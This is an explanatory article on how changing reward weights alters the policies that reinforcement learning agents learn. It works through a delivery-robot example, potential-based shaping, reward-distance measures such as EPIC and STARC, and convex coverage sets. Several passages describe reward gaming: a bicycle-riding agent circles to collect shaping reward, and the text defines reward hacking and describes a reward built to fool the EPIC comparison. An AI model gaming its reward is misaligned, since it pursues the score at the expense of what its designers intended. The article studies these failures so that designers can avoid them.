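# How changing reward weights alters the policy a reinforcement learning agent learns

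## Rewards, weights and action tables

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that collect more reward in total. Several things matter in most practical tasks, so designers often measure each one separately, multiply each measurement by a number that expresses its importance, and add up the results. The measured quantities are the reward terms, and the numbers that multiply them are the reward weights.

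Suppose a robot carrying parcels through a building earns 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 point for every step, and loses 7 points if it breaks a vase on the way. Under these weights, its best course is a long detour around the vase. If the owner finds the detour slow and doubles the step penalty to 2 points, the robot's best course is to stay at its dock, because every route now loses more points than the delivery earns.

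The toy robot illustrates a general difficulty. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual workflow as a loop in which engineers guess rewards and penalties, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Its example is a power plant whose operators want to double average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because outcomes may respond non-linearly to the weights. The size of a change in rewards is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant has no effect on behaviour, whereas swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it substantially.

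### The decision problem

A state is a description of the agent's situation, detailed enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. An action is a choice available to the agent in that state. The transition is the move to the next state. If it involves chance, each possible next state has a fixed probability. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

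Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onward. In tasks that never end, this sum could grow without limit, so designers usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, and there is no discounting when γ = 1, which works if every episode (one run from a starting state to an end) is sure to stop.

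A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. When the states are few and the policy picks a single action in each, the whole policy fits in an action table with one row per state. The Q-value of an action is the total reward expected from taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. If that policy is the best one available, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

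Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and E is the average over random outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A terminal state, where the episode ends, contributes zero. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

### Weighted rewards and value vectors

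With k reward terms f₁ to fₖ and weights w₁ to wₖ, the reward at each step is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

and a penalty is simply a term with a negative weight. The weights are constants, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, so the weights also factor out of the expected return. For any policy, the expected return is w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, where Vᵢ is the expected (and, if γ is below 1, discounted) total of term i under that policy. The list (V₁, …, Vₖ) is the policy's value vector.

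A policy's value vector depends on the policy and the environment, not on the weights. A weight edit changes one or more weights but leaves the reward terms the same, so it doesn't change any policy's value vector. It does change the score computed from each vector, and so may change which policy ranks first.

The vector is also useful for diagnosis. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a household robot destroyed a vase. An agent with a single combined value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. If the agent keeps its objectives separate, it can report that swerving would have cut the chance of hitting the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. An owner who dislikes the robot's choice can then tell whether the fault lies in the estimated risk to the dog or in the weights, which need editing only if the estimate was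 right and they gave that risk too much importance.

A weighted sum of reward terms cannot express every preference. For example, no single weight on breakages can make the second breakage in a day matter far more than the first. Hayes and colleagues show that non-linear preferences over whole outcomes generally invalidate the Bellman equation, because the value of the future then depends on what has already happened. Linear weights avoid this problem. With them, at least one of the best policies always takes a single fixed action in each state, so an action table is enough.

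### The delivery robot in full

The robot starts at the Dock. There it can *stay*, which ends the episode, or *go*, which takes one step to reach the Fork. At the Fork, *short* takes one more step, breaks a vase and delivers the parcel, while *long* takes five more steps and delivers the parcel without breaking anything. Both actions end the episode. Nothing is random and there is no discounting, so it makes no difference whether the long route counts as one action or as five forced moves along a corridor.

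The reward is 10 per delivery, minus wT per step, minus wB per broken vase. The agent can behave in three ways from the Dock, each with its own value vector. Their totals before and after the owner's edit are as follows.

| Course | Deliveries | Steps | Breakages | Total at wT = 1, wB = 7 | Total at wT = 2, wB = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| go, then short | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
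| go, then long | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The totals determine what the robot does from the Dock. Working backwards from the Fork with the Bellman equation fills in the whole action table. At wT = 1, short is worth 10 − 1 − 7 = 2 and long is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the entry for the Fork is long. At the Dock, go takes one step and leads to a state worth 5, so it is worth −1 + 5 = 4. Stay is worth 0, so the entry for the Dock is go.

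At wT = 2, short is worth 10 − 2 − 7 = 1 and long is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so the Fork entry becomes short. Go is then worth −2 + 1 = −1, which is less than the 0 for stay, so stay is the better action.

| State | Action at wT = 1, wB = 7 | Action at wT = 2, wB = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | go | stay |
| Fork | long | short |

Changing only wT changes the action in both rows. The vase penalty is still 7, but the new table has the robot breaking the vase at the Fork. The robot no longer reaches the Fork from the Dock, so a reader who looked only at that row would misjudge the robot's behaviour. The switching points, the weights at which two actions tie and the best choice changes, lie between wT = 1 and wT = 2.

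Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to a doctoral thesis, gives an even simpler case with three sizes of reward and no routes. One action collects the middle reward on each of the first four steps. The other misses those rewards but collects the top reward on the fifth. If the top reward rises while the other two stay fixed, the second action eventually becomes worth more than the first, and the policy switches to it.

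### Learning the table

The calculation above used full knowledge of the building. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does without it. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values, acts, and after each transition corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Suppose wT = 1, α = 0.5, the Fork entries already hold their correct values of 2 and 5, and the entry for go at the Dock is still 0. The robot goes and receives a reward of −1, so the target is −1 + 5 = 4. The error is 4, and the entry rises by half of that, to 2. The next two trips raise it to 3 and then 3.5, and further trips bring it closer to 4.

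The same rule spreads a weight change through a table that was correct for the old weights. Suppose the owner switches to wT = 2 and the robot keeps learning, always taking the action with the higher estimate. On the first trip the reward for go is −2, but the Fork still has its old value of 5, so the target is 3 and the entry for go falls only from 4 to 3.5. Over the next four trips the entry drops to 2, 1, 0.25 and finally −0.25. The robot makes two deliveries by the long route, then starts breaking vases, and from the sixth episode on it stays at the Dock. Unless it sometimes tries actions at random, the Fork entries then stop changing before either reaches its correct value.

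The theory of Q-learning relies on random exploration. *Reward Machines* (2020) states the standard guarantee that the table converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Real training stops long before that. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, tested a teaching program on a 25-cell grid with a goal worth 10 points, two pits worth −10 and a penalty of 0.1 per step. After 50,000 episodes, the learned action was optimal in 98.5% of non-terminal states on average over ten runs, and the mistakes were in cells that the agent seldom visited.

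Jueng then edited the reward for falling into a pit, which amounts to changing one weight. At +5, the best policy still walks eight steps to the goal, for a discounted return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the nearest pit. But the trained agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, because the pit was closer and ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. Going to the pit becomes optimal only once its reward exceeds 7.774. The trained agent behaved the same way at +20 as at +5, but its behaviour was optimal at +20 and the result of poor exploration at +5. Jueng first interpreted the +5 result as reward hacking, in which an agent gains reward at the expense of what the designer wants, but corrected this after computing the optimal policy.

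Tables also become impractical when a state includes camera images or the positions of many moving bodies, because there are far too many possible values for one row each. The table is then usually replaced by a function approximator, a model with shared parameters and most often a neural network. Because the parameters are shared, correcting the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others, including those that were already right. The convergence guarantee for tables does not automatically carry over. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a Q-learning target with a weighted cost subtracted from the reward, and adds that the formula alone does not guarantee convergence with a function approximator. It also describes the subtraction as a new reward function, not a new learning method. Changing reward weights generally has the same effect, in that the algorithm stays the same but its objective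 changes.

### Weight edits and other changes

Two other changes can look like weight edits in the robot's behaviour, and they have different consequences for anything the designer has already computed.

The first case is adding a reward term. Suppose neighbours complain about noise on the long route. Nobody measured noise, so the three value vectors have no entry for it, and someone must collect new data before any weight on it can be judged. This is true even if the designer formally treats noise as a term that always had a weight of zero. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic control example in which planners treat pollution as one objective, inspect a map of the results, and find high levels around a school. The planners then split the objective into one for the city overall and one for sensitive areas, a distinction that no weight on the original term could have made.

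A reward term can also change while its weight is fixed. In *IncentRL*, the cost is computed from probability distributions, so the reward drifts if the agent learns one of them during training.

The second is a change to the environment. Suppose the building manager opens a door that shortens the long route from five steps after the Fork to three. The vector for that route changes from (1, 6, 0) to (1, 4, 0). At wT = 2 and wB = 7 its total becomes 10 − 8 = 2, so delivering is once again the robot's best course, even though no weight has changed. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction between changes in preferences and changes in dynamics. A change in preferences leaves the decision process as it was, so old value vectors remain valid, whereas a change in dynamics may make them all out of date.

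### Edits before training and edits in use

The effect of changing a weight depends on when it is changed as much as on the kind of change. If the designer edits a weight before training, the new reward affects everything the agent learns. If the owner edits it when the robot has stopped learning and is working from a finished action table, the robot's behavior stays the same, because the table doesn't contain the weights. A robot trained at wT = 1 will keep taking the long route however high the owner sets the penalty. The edit takes effect only if the agent resumes learning or its designers have built in another way for the weights to affect its decisions.

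An agent that resumes learning behaves poorly while its policy adapts, as the robot's five trips after the edit showed. For users whose preferences shift over time, Hayes and colleagues recommend avoiding this period by learning a set of policies in advance and switching between them.

Another option is to store the expected total of each reward term for each action and apply the weights when choosing an action. Ide, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football*, did this for all 22 players, using data from 95 matches in Japan's J1 League. They split each Q-value into expected totals of tactical features and a separate vector of weights, so an analyst can apply different tactical priorities afterwards. Their estimates assume that play continues as it did in the recorded matches, which limits what changing the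 weights later can show.

Suppose the robot has stored totals under its original policy, in which go leads to the long route, and the owner then sets wT = 2 and wB = 5. The stored vector for go, (1, 6, 0), now scores −2, so the robot stays. But the short route is now better at the Fork, and taking it would earn 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. The stored totals are still accurate for the old policy, but they lead to the wrong action at the Dock because the best route from the Fork has changed.

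## Edits that leave the best policy unchanged

The delivery robot's owner changed the action in both rows of the table by doubling one penalty, but doubling all three weights would have changed neither row. With 20 points for a delivery, 2 lost per step and 14 lost per vase, the long route earns 8, the short route earns 2 and staying earns 0. Every total is twice what it was, so the ranking is the same. Some edits leave the best policy unchanged in every environment, while others do so only under conditions that a real training run may not meet.

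### Scaling all the weights

Because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum, multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every policy's return by c, and the best policy stays the best. Humphrys compares this to changing the unit of measurement, and proves it by showing that the Q-values are all multiplied by c and so keep their order in each state. c must be positive because at c = 0 all policies tie, and a negative c makes the worst policy the best.

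So the best policy depends only on the ratios between the weights. A designer with three weights sets only two independent ratios, and raising the delivery reward from 10 to 20 has the same effect on the best policy as halving both penalties.

If the reward takes only two values, even their ratio doesn't affect the best policy, at least in a task that never ends. Subtracting the lower value from both and dividing by the gap always gives 1 and 0, so rewards of 10 and 9 lead to the same best policy as rewards of 10 and 0. Humphrys shows that sizes start to matter with three values. The same normalisation fixes the top reward at 1 and the bottom at 0, but the middle one can lie anywhere between them. In Humphrys's five-step example, with a discount factor of 0.9, four middle rewards are worth more than one top reward only if the middle reward is above about 0.19. Weighted sums of several terms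 usually produce more than two values, so the terms' relative weights usually matter.

### Adding a constant to every step

The two-value argument involves subtracting a constant from the reward at every step. In an endless task with discount factor γ below 1, adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes every policy's return by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies can't change.

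Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy when episodes differ in length, because a longer episode collects the constant more often. With wT = 1 and wB = 3, the short route earns 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and the long route earns 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot takes the short one. A bonus of 0.5 per step raises the two-step short route to 6 and the six-step long route to 7, so the robot takes the long one. The two routes tie at a bonus of 0.25. Adding the 0.5 bonus has the same effect as cutting wT from 1 to 0.5.

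### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent that learns slowly, but these can accidentally change the best policy. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal and nothing for moves away. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and loses 1 when it moves back, so it can collect points for ever by going round in a circle. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle did this, driving in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

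Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace such bugs to extra rewards that lack a particular form. To get that form, the designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting, a bicycle that gains 3 points for moving forward now loses 3 for moving back, and a full circle adds nothing. The general proof adds up F over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each step as usual:

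[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In an endless discounted task with bounded potentials, the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, it is zero if every terminal state has a potential of zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it is the same for every policy because a policy can't influence the starting state.

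Klassen reaches the same result from the Bellman equation. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the actions in that state still compare the same way. This holds for the Q-values under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

At wT = 2 and wB = 7, the robot's best course is to stay at the Dock. If the owner adds a reward of 5 for reaching the Fork, the total for leaving the Dock and taking the short route rises from −1 to 4, so the robot takes that route and breaks the vase. If the owner instead gives the Fork a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0, the robot gains 5 on arriving at the Fork and loses 5 on leaving it. The total remains −1, so the robot stays at the Dock.

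The condition on terminal states also explains why adding a constant bonus c at every step can change the best policy when episodes end. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this bonus is a case of shaping in an endless discounted task, because a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state makes F equal to c. When episodes end, the terminal potential must be zero, which rules out using the same nonzero potential in every state.

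Some reward terms already have the shaping form, so their weights make little or no difference. Suppose the robot earns points for each metre it moves towards the customer and loses as many for each metre it moves away. The term adds up to the full distance on either route, so no weight on it can change the choice at the Fork. The weight can still affect the choice at the Dock, because staying there ends the episode with no progress, and a large enough weight will make the robot set out.

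Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any extra reward that lacks the potential form may lead to suboptimal policies, although they note in the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that further assumptions about the decision process can prevent this. Gleave and colleagues state this more exactly: for any such addition, there is some reward and some set of transition probabilities under which none of the old best policies is still best. The addition can still be harmless in a particular building. At wT = 1 and wB = 7, the bonus of 0.5 per step raises the long route's total reward from 4 to 7 and the short route's from 1 to 2, so the robot takes the long route with or without the bonus.

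Shaping can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values include the potential. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess at the Q-values.

### When overall scale matters

The scaling rule assumes that the agent maximises only expected reward. Under entropy regularisation, the agent also receives a bonus for randomness, scaled by the temperature. Doubling every reward weight at a fixed temperature halves the importance of this bonus relative to the reward.

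At wT = 1 and wB = 3, the short route is worth 6 from the Fork and the long one 5. With a temperature of 1, the regularised policy takes the short route with probability 0.73. After the owner doubles all the weights, the gap is 2 points and the probability rises to 0.88. Scaling the temperature by the same factor as the weights would have kept it at 0.73. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves such policies unchanged, but positive scaling can change them. Shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same.

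Reward clipping also breaks the rule. Some training programs cut off any single reward outside a fixed range, to keep very large values from disrupting learning. Suppose the robot's program clips rewards to between −10 and 10 and counts the long route as five moves. At wT = 1 and wB = 7, no reward reaches the limit, and the long route totals 4 to the short route's 1. If all the weights are doubled, the last move of the long route should earn 20 − 2 = 18, but the program cuts it to 10, so the route's total falls from 8 to 0. The short route's largest single reward is 4, so its total stays at 2. The robot now takes the short route and breaks the vase, because clipping has reduced the long route's delivery reward but none of the penalties.

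Other training methods automatically undo part of a change in reward scale, for instance by normalising advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average.

### Measuring how different two rewards are

The numerical distance between two weight vectors is therefore a poor guide to how differently the agent will behave. If the robot's weights are (10, 1, 7), doubling all of them moves the vector by about 12.2 and changes nothing in the action table, while raising wT from 1 to 2 moves it by 1 and changes both rows. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give the extreme cases in *STARC*. A reward and a large multiple of it can be any distance apart and still rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost the same numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

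Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore harmless differences. It compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. The first step is to choose a distribution over states, another over actions, and a third, the coverage distribution, over the transitions on which to compare the rewards. The second step puts each reward R into a standard form:

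C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are independent random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over all three. Substituting F for R shows that the formula removes shaping completely. If m is the average potential of a random state, the four parts of the formula become γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ²m − γΦ(s′), Φ(s) − γm, and γm − γ²m. These add up to zero, so a reward has the same standard form with or without shaping.

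The third step is to sample transitions from the coverage distribution and compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. Positive scaling and constant offsets don't change ρ. The last step is to convert ρ into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scale, shift and shaping as the changes that EPIC ignores. Ignoring shifts is right for discounted tasks that never end but can mislead in the robot's case. If the comparison adds the 0.5 bonus to every transition, EPIC gives a distance of zero, although the bonus can send the robot down a different route. To detect the difference, the comparison has to include the time after the episode ends, when the robot receives no more bonuses.

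In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and each of four learned rewards, using transitions from random behaviour, and then trained agents on each reward. Two of the learned rewards had distances of 0.036 and 0.069. Agents trained on them scored −5.47 and −5.57 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.572 and 0.776, and their agents scored −27.3 and −30.7.

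The authors also built a reward to defeat EPIC. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. Random behaviour seldom reached that spot, so the EPIC distance was only 0.017, yet agents trained on this reward scored −30.4. Adding an expert's transitions to the random ones raised the distance to 0.397. How informative a small EPIC distance is therefore depends on the transitions used to compute it. Broad coverage also has a drawback, because the standard form of EPIC draws its random states independently and so includes transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

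STARC (standardised reward comparison) uses the environment's actual transition probabilities. It first removes shaping and any difference in how an action's reward is split among its possible next states. For example, if an action leads to two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 4 points in one and 0 in the other is equivalent to 2 points in both. STARC then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

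The STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance limits regret, the true return lost by choosing policies according to the other reward. A large distance guarantees that some such choice loses substantial return. Both bounds are relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, which shaping can inflate without changing that gap. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, since in some environments actions have no effect. STARC can guarantee one because it is defined for one environment at a time.

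In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. In a simulated robot-arm task, however, the STARC estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, compared with 1.7 for a reward and its negative. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which always raises the estimate. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, so they are safer for comparing candidate edits than for deciding whether a single edit is harmless.

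### Which rewards share a best policy

Edits other than scaling and shaping can also leave the best policy unchanged. At wT = 1, raising the vase penalty from 7 to 9 lowers the short route's total from 1 to −1, but the long route still earns 4 and the action table stays the same.

For a fixed environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe every reward that has the same set of best policies as a given one. One can build such a reward by assigning each state s any value Ψ(s), then choosing rewards so that, for every action in s, the expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) if the action was optimal before, and is less than Ψ(s) by any amount if it wasn't. Raising the vase penalty from 7 to 9 meets this condition because it only makes an already suboptimal action worse.

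Raising the vase penalty from 7 to 9 does change the order of the other policies. The short route's return falls from 1 to −1, which puts it below staying at the Dock, whose return is 0. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution of reward among next states. The change in order matters when training doesn't reach the best policy, because a robot that hasn't found the long route will break the vase at a penalty of 7 but stay at the Dock at a penalty of 9.

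| Change to the reward | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? | Same action probabilities at a fixed temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by a positive number | yes | yes | not in general |
| Add potential-based shaping | yes | yes | yes |
| Add a constant per step, endless discounted task | yes | yes | yes |
| Add a constant per step, episodes of varying length | not in general | not in general | not in general |
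| Raise wB from 7 to 9 at wT = 1 | yes | no | no |

An edit like the one in the last row is harmless only while the environment stays the same. If builders block the long route, a robot with a vase penalty of 7 delivers by the short route, for a total of 1, while a robot with a penalty of 9 stays at the Dock. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping remain harmless after such a change because neither proof depends on the transition probabilities.

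## The weights at which the best action switches

Changing the reward weights changes the best policy only if the weights cross a switching point. Once the policies' value vectors are known, finding these points takes no further training, because each policy's score is a linear function of the weights.

### The best score as a function of the weights

Suppose the robot's owner fixes the delivery reward at 10 and the vase penalty at 5, and varies only the step penalty. The three value vectors then give three straight lines:

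stay: 0

short: 10 − 2wT − 5 = 5 − 2wT

long: 10 − 6wT

The best achievable score at any wT is the height of the highest line. It starts at 10 when wT = 0 and follows the long route's line down to 2.5 at wT = 1.25, where the two routes tie. It then follows the short route's line down to 0 at wT = 2.5 and stays at 0 after that.

The same reasoning works for any number of terms. A policy's score is the weighted sum w·v = w₁V₁ + … + wₖVₖ, which is linear in the weights. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many action tables, and for any weights at least one of them is a best policy. The best score is therefore the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Halfway between two weight settings, for example, each policy's score is the average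 of its scores at those settings. Neither of those scores can exceed the best score at its setting, so no policy can beat the average of the two best scores.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) calls this graph the upper surface. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optimal value of each state is also convex and piecewise linear in the weights, so the graph of the optimal value at the Fork has the same kind of shape.

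The upper surface divides the space of weights into regions. A policy with vector v is best wherever w·v ≥ w·v′ for every other policy's vector v′. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where they all hold is convex and has flat sides. A policy that is best at two settings of the weights is therefore also best at every setting on the straight line between them, and the designer can skip testing those.

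### The robot's map

At the Fork, the long route takes four more steps than the short one and saves a vase. It is the better choice when a vase costs more than four steps, that is, when wB > 4wT. At the Dock, the robot should go if either route has a positive total, which means 6wT < 10 for the long route or 2wT + wB < 10 for the short one. Putting these together gives three regions:

- The long route is best when wB > 4wT and wT < 1.67.
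- The short route is best when wB < 4wT and 2wT + wB < 10.
- Staying is best when wT > 1.67 and 2wT + wB > 10.

The regions meet at wT = 5/3 (about 1.67) and wB = 20/3 (about 6.67), where all three courses score 0. If the vase penalty is above 20/3, no step penalty makes the short route the best course from the Dock. The action tables for two vase penalties follow.

| wB | wT | Dock | Fork | Behaviour from the Dock |
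|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 1.25 | go | long | delivers, vase intact |
| 5 | 1.25 to 2.5 | go | short | delivers, vase broken |
| 5 | above 2.5 | stay | short | no delivery |
| 7 | below 1.67 | go | long | delivers, vase intact |
| 7 | 1.67 to 1.75 | stay | long | no delivery |
| 7 | above 1.75 | stay | short | no delivery |

With wB = 5, an owner who raises wT from 1 to 2 to get faster deliveries also gets broken vases, although the vase penalty hasn't changed. Breaking a vase at the Fork saves four steps. At wT = 1, the vase penalty equals the penalty for five steps, so the agent does better by avoiding the vase. At wT = 2, it equals the penalty for only two and a half steps, so the agent does better by breaking it.

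With wB = 7, the owner's edit from the first section passes two switching points. The entry for the Dock changes at 1.67, and the robot stops leaving the Dock. The entry for the Fork changes later, at 1.75.

### What raising one weight does to its own term

The owner who raised wT did at least get fewer steps. That holds in general, and the proof needs only two inequalities. Let v be the value vector of a best policy for weights w, and v′ that of a best policy for weights w′. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

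w·v ≥ w·v′

w′·v′ ≥ w′·v

Adding the inequalities and moving everything to one side gives

(w′ − w)·(v′ − v) ≥ 0

If the edit changes only weight i, every other component of w′ − w is zero, and the condition reduces to (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)(V′ᵢ − Vᵢ) ≥ 0. Raising one weight alone therefore never lowers the expected total of its own term. For a penalty the signs reverse, so a heavier penalty never increases the total it penalises. The graph of the best score against wT gives the same result, because its slope is minus the number of steps and the slope of a convex graph never decreases. With wB = 5, the slopes are −6, −2 and 0.

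The other terms can rise or fall. As wT rises past 1.25 and then 2.5, the robot's steps fall from 6 to 2 and then to 0. Its breakages rise from 0 to 1 and then return to 0, while its deliveries stay at 1 and then drop to 0.

When an edit changes several weights at once, the inequality limits only the combined effect, so the agent can do worse on one term even though that term's weight has increased. Suppose the owner has wT = 1 and wB = 5, doubles wT to get faster deliveries, and raises wB to 5.5 to protect the vases. The short route now earns 10 − 4 − 5.5 = 0.5, against −2 for the long route and 0 for staying. The robot therefore takes the short route and starts breaking vases, even though the penalty for breaking them has gone up.

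The proof makes no assumption about the environment, but it requires both policies to be the best for their weights. If training only gets within ε of the best score each time, each inequality can fail by up to ε, and the product (w′ − w)·(v′ − v) can be as low as −2ε. For example, if wT rises by 0.1 and both policies are within 0.5 points of the best score, the number of steps could increase by up to 10. With the same ε, a smaller change in wT would allow a larger increase. Therefore, if a robot takes clearly more steps after its step penalty goes up and nothing else changes, that is a sign of incomplete training, provided the step counts are accurate.

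### A set of policies that covers every weighting

A designer who doesn't yet know the final weights can prepare a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains at least one best policy for every setting of the weights. For the robot, the three courses form such a set. If the owner will never set wB below 6.67, staying and the long route are enough.

Roijers and colleagues distinguish the coverage set from the convex hull, which they define as all the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. The policy of tossing a coin at the Fork belongs to the hull because it is one of the best policies when wB is exactly 4wT and both routes are worth taking. But it is never the only best policy, so a coverage set need not include it. When policies may choose actions at random, the hull can be infinite even though a finite coverage set exists.

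In their example, such a set helps a company whose mine yields several minerals. Each policy's value vector lists the expected kilos of each mineral, and the weights are the day's prices. The company can compute the set in advance and choose a policy from it each morning, which takes much less computation than planning again whenever prices change.

Building the set by training at many evenly spaced weights wastes much of the effort when regions differ in size. With wB = 5, training the robot at every whole number for wT from 0 to 10 gives the long route twice, the short route once and staying eight times. *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) reports the same problem in robot motion planning, where uniformly sampled weights produced a set of similar trajectories.

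Optimistic linear support chooses the weights one at a time, using what earlier training runs have found. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, set out the procedure for non-negative weights that sum to 1:

1. Put the extreme weightings, in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, at the front of a queue.
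2. Take the weighting at the front, train a policy for it, and record the policy's value vector.
3. If the vector is new, delete any queued weighting at which it beats all the earlier ones. Then find the new corner weights, which are the settings where the highest recorded score changes slope.
4. Give each new corner a priority equal to the largest improvement that an undiscovered policy could bring there. A linear program computes this from the fact that no policy can beat the best score at a weighting already solved.
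5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The method is optimistic because it ranks corners by the most the score could improve at each. Suppose the robot's designer knows that wB = 5 and that wT will lie between 0 and 3. Training at the two ends finds the long route, which scores 10 at wT = 0, and staying, which scores 0 at wT = 3. Both policies score 0 at wT = 1.67, which is the corner. The best score is convex, so it can't lie above the straight line between the two solved points. The line's height at the corner, 4.44, is therefore the most an undiscovered policy could improve the score there.

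The third run, at wT = 1.67, finds the short route, which scores 1.67. This creates new corners at wT = 1.25 and wT = 2.5, with possible improvements of 1.25 and 0.625. Two more runs, one at each corner, find nothing better, so the queue is empty and the set is complete. These corners are also the switching points, so the designer now knows both.

Checking only the corners is enough, by a theorem that Alegre and colleagues credit to Cheng (1988). Between corners, the best recorded score is linear and the true best score is convex. The gap between them is therefore convex and largest at a corner, so if the score can't improve at any corner, it can't improve at any other weights. The number of runs grows at most in proportion to the number of policies in the set plus the number of corners, which is 3 + 2 for the robot. A designer can also stop early, once no corner could gain more than a chosen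 tolerance. If training is only approximately optimal, the resulting set is approximately complete.

Alegre and colleagues tested an extended version, which also combines the stored policies, on a simulated robot arm with four targets, using neural networks instead of tables. It solved the problem after five rounds of training. Choosing weights at random, or always training on the weighting where the stored policies did worst, had not matched it after 15 rounds.

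### Outcomes that no weights can reach

The convex coverage set leaves out some policies that a user might prefer. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three time slots left before it must recharge. A ride within either neighbourhood takes one slot, and so does the drive from A to B. The taxi can therefore serve three rides in A (3, 0), one in each neighbourhood (1, 1), or two in B (0, 2).

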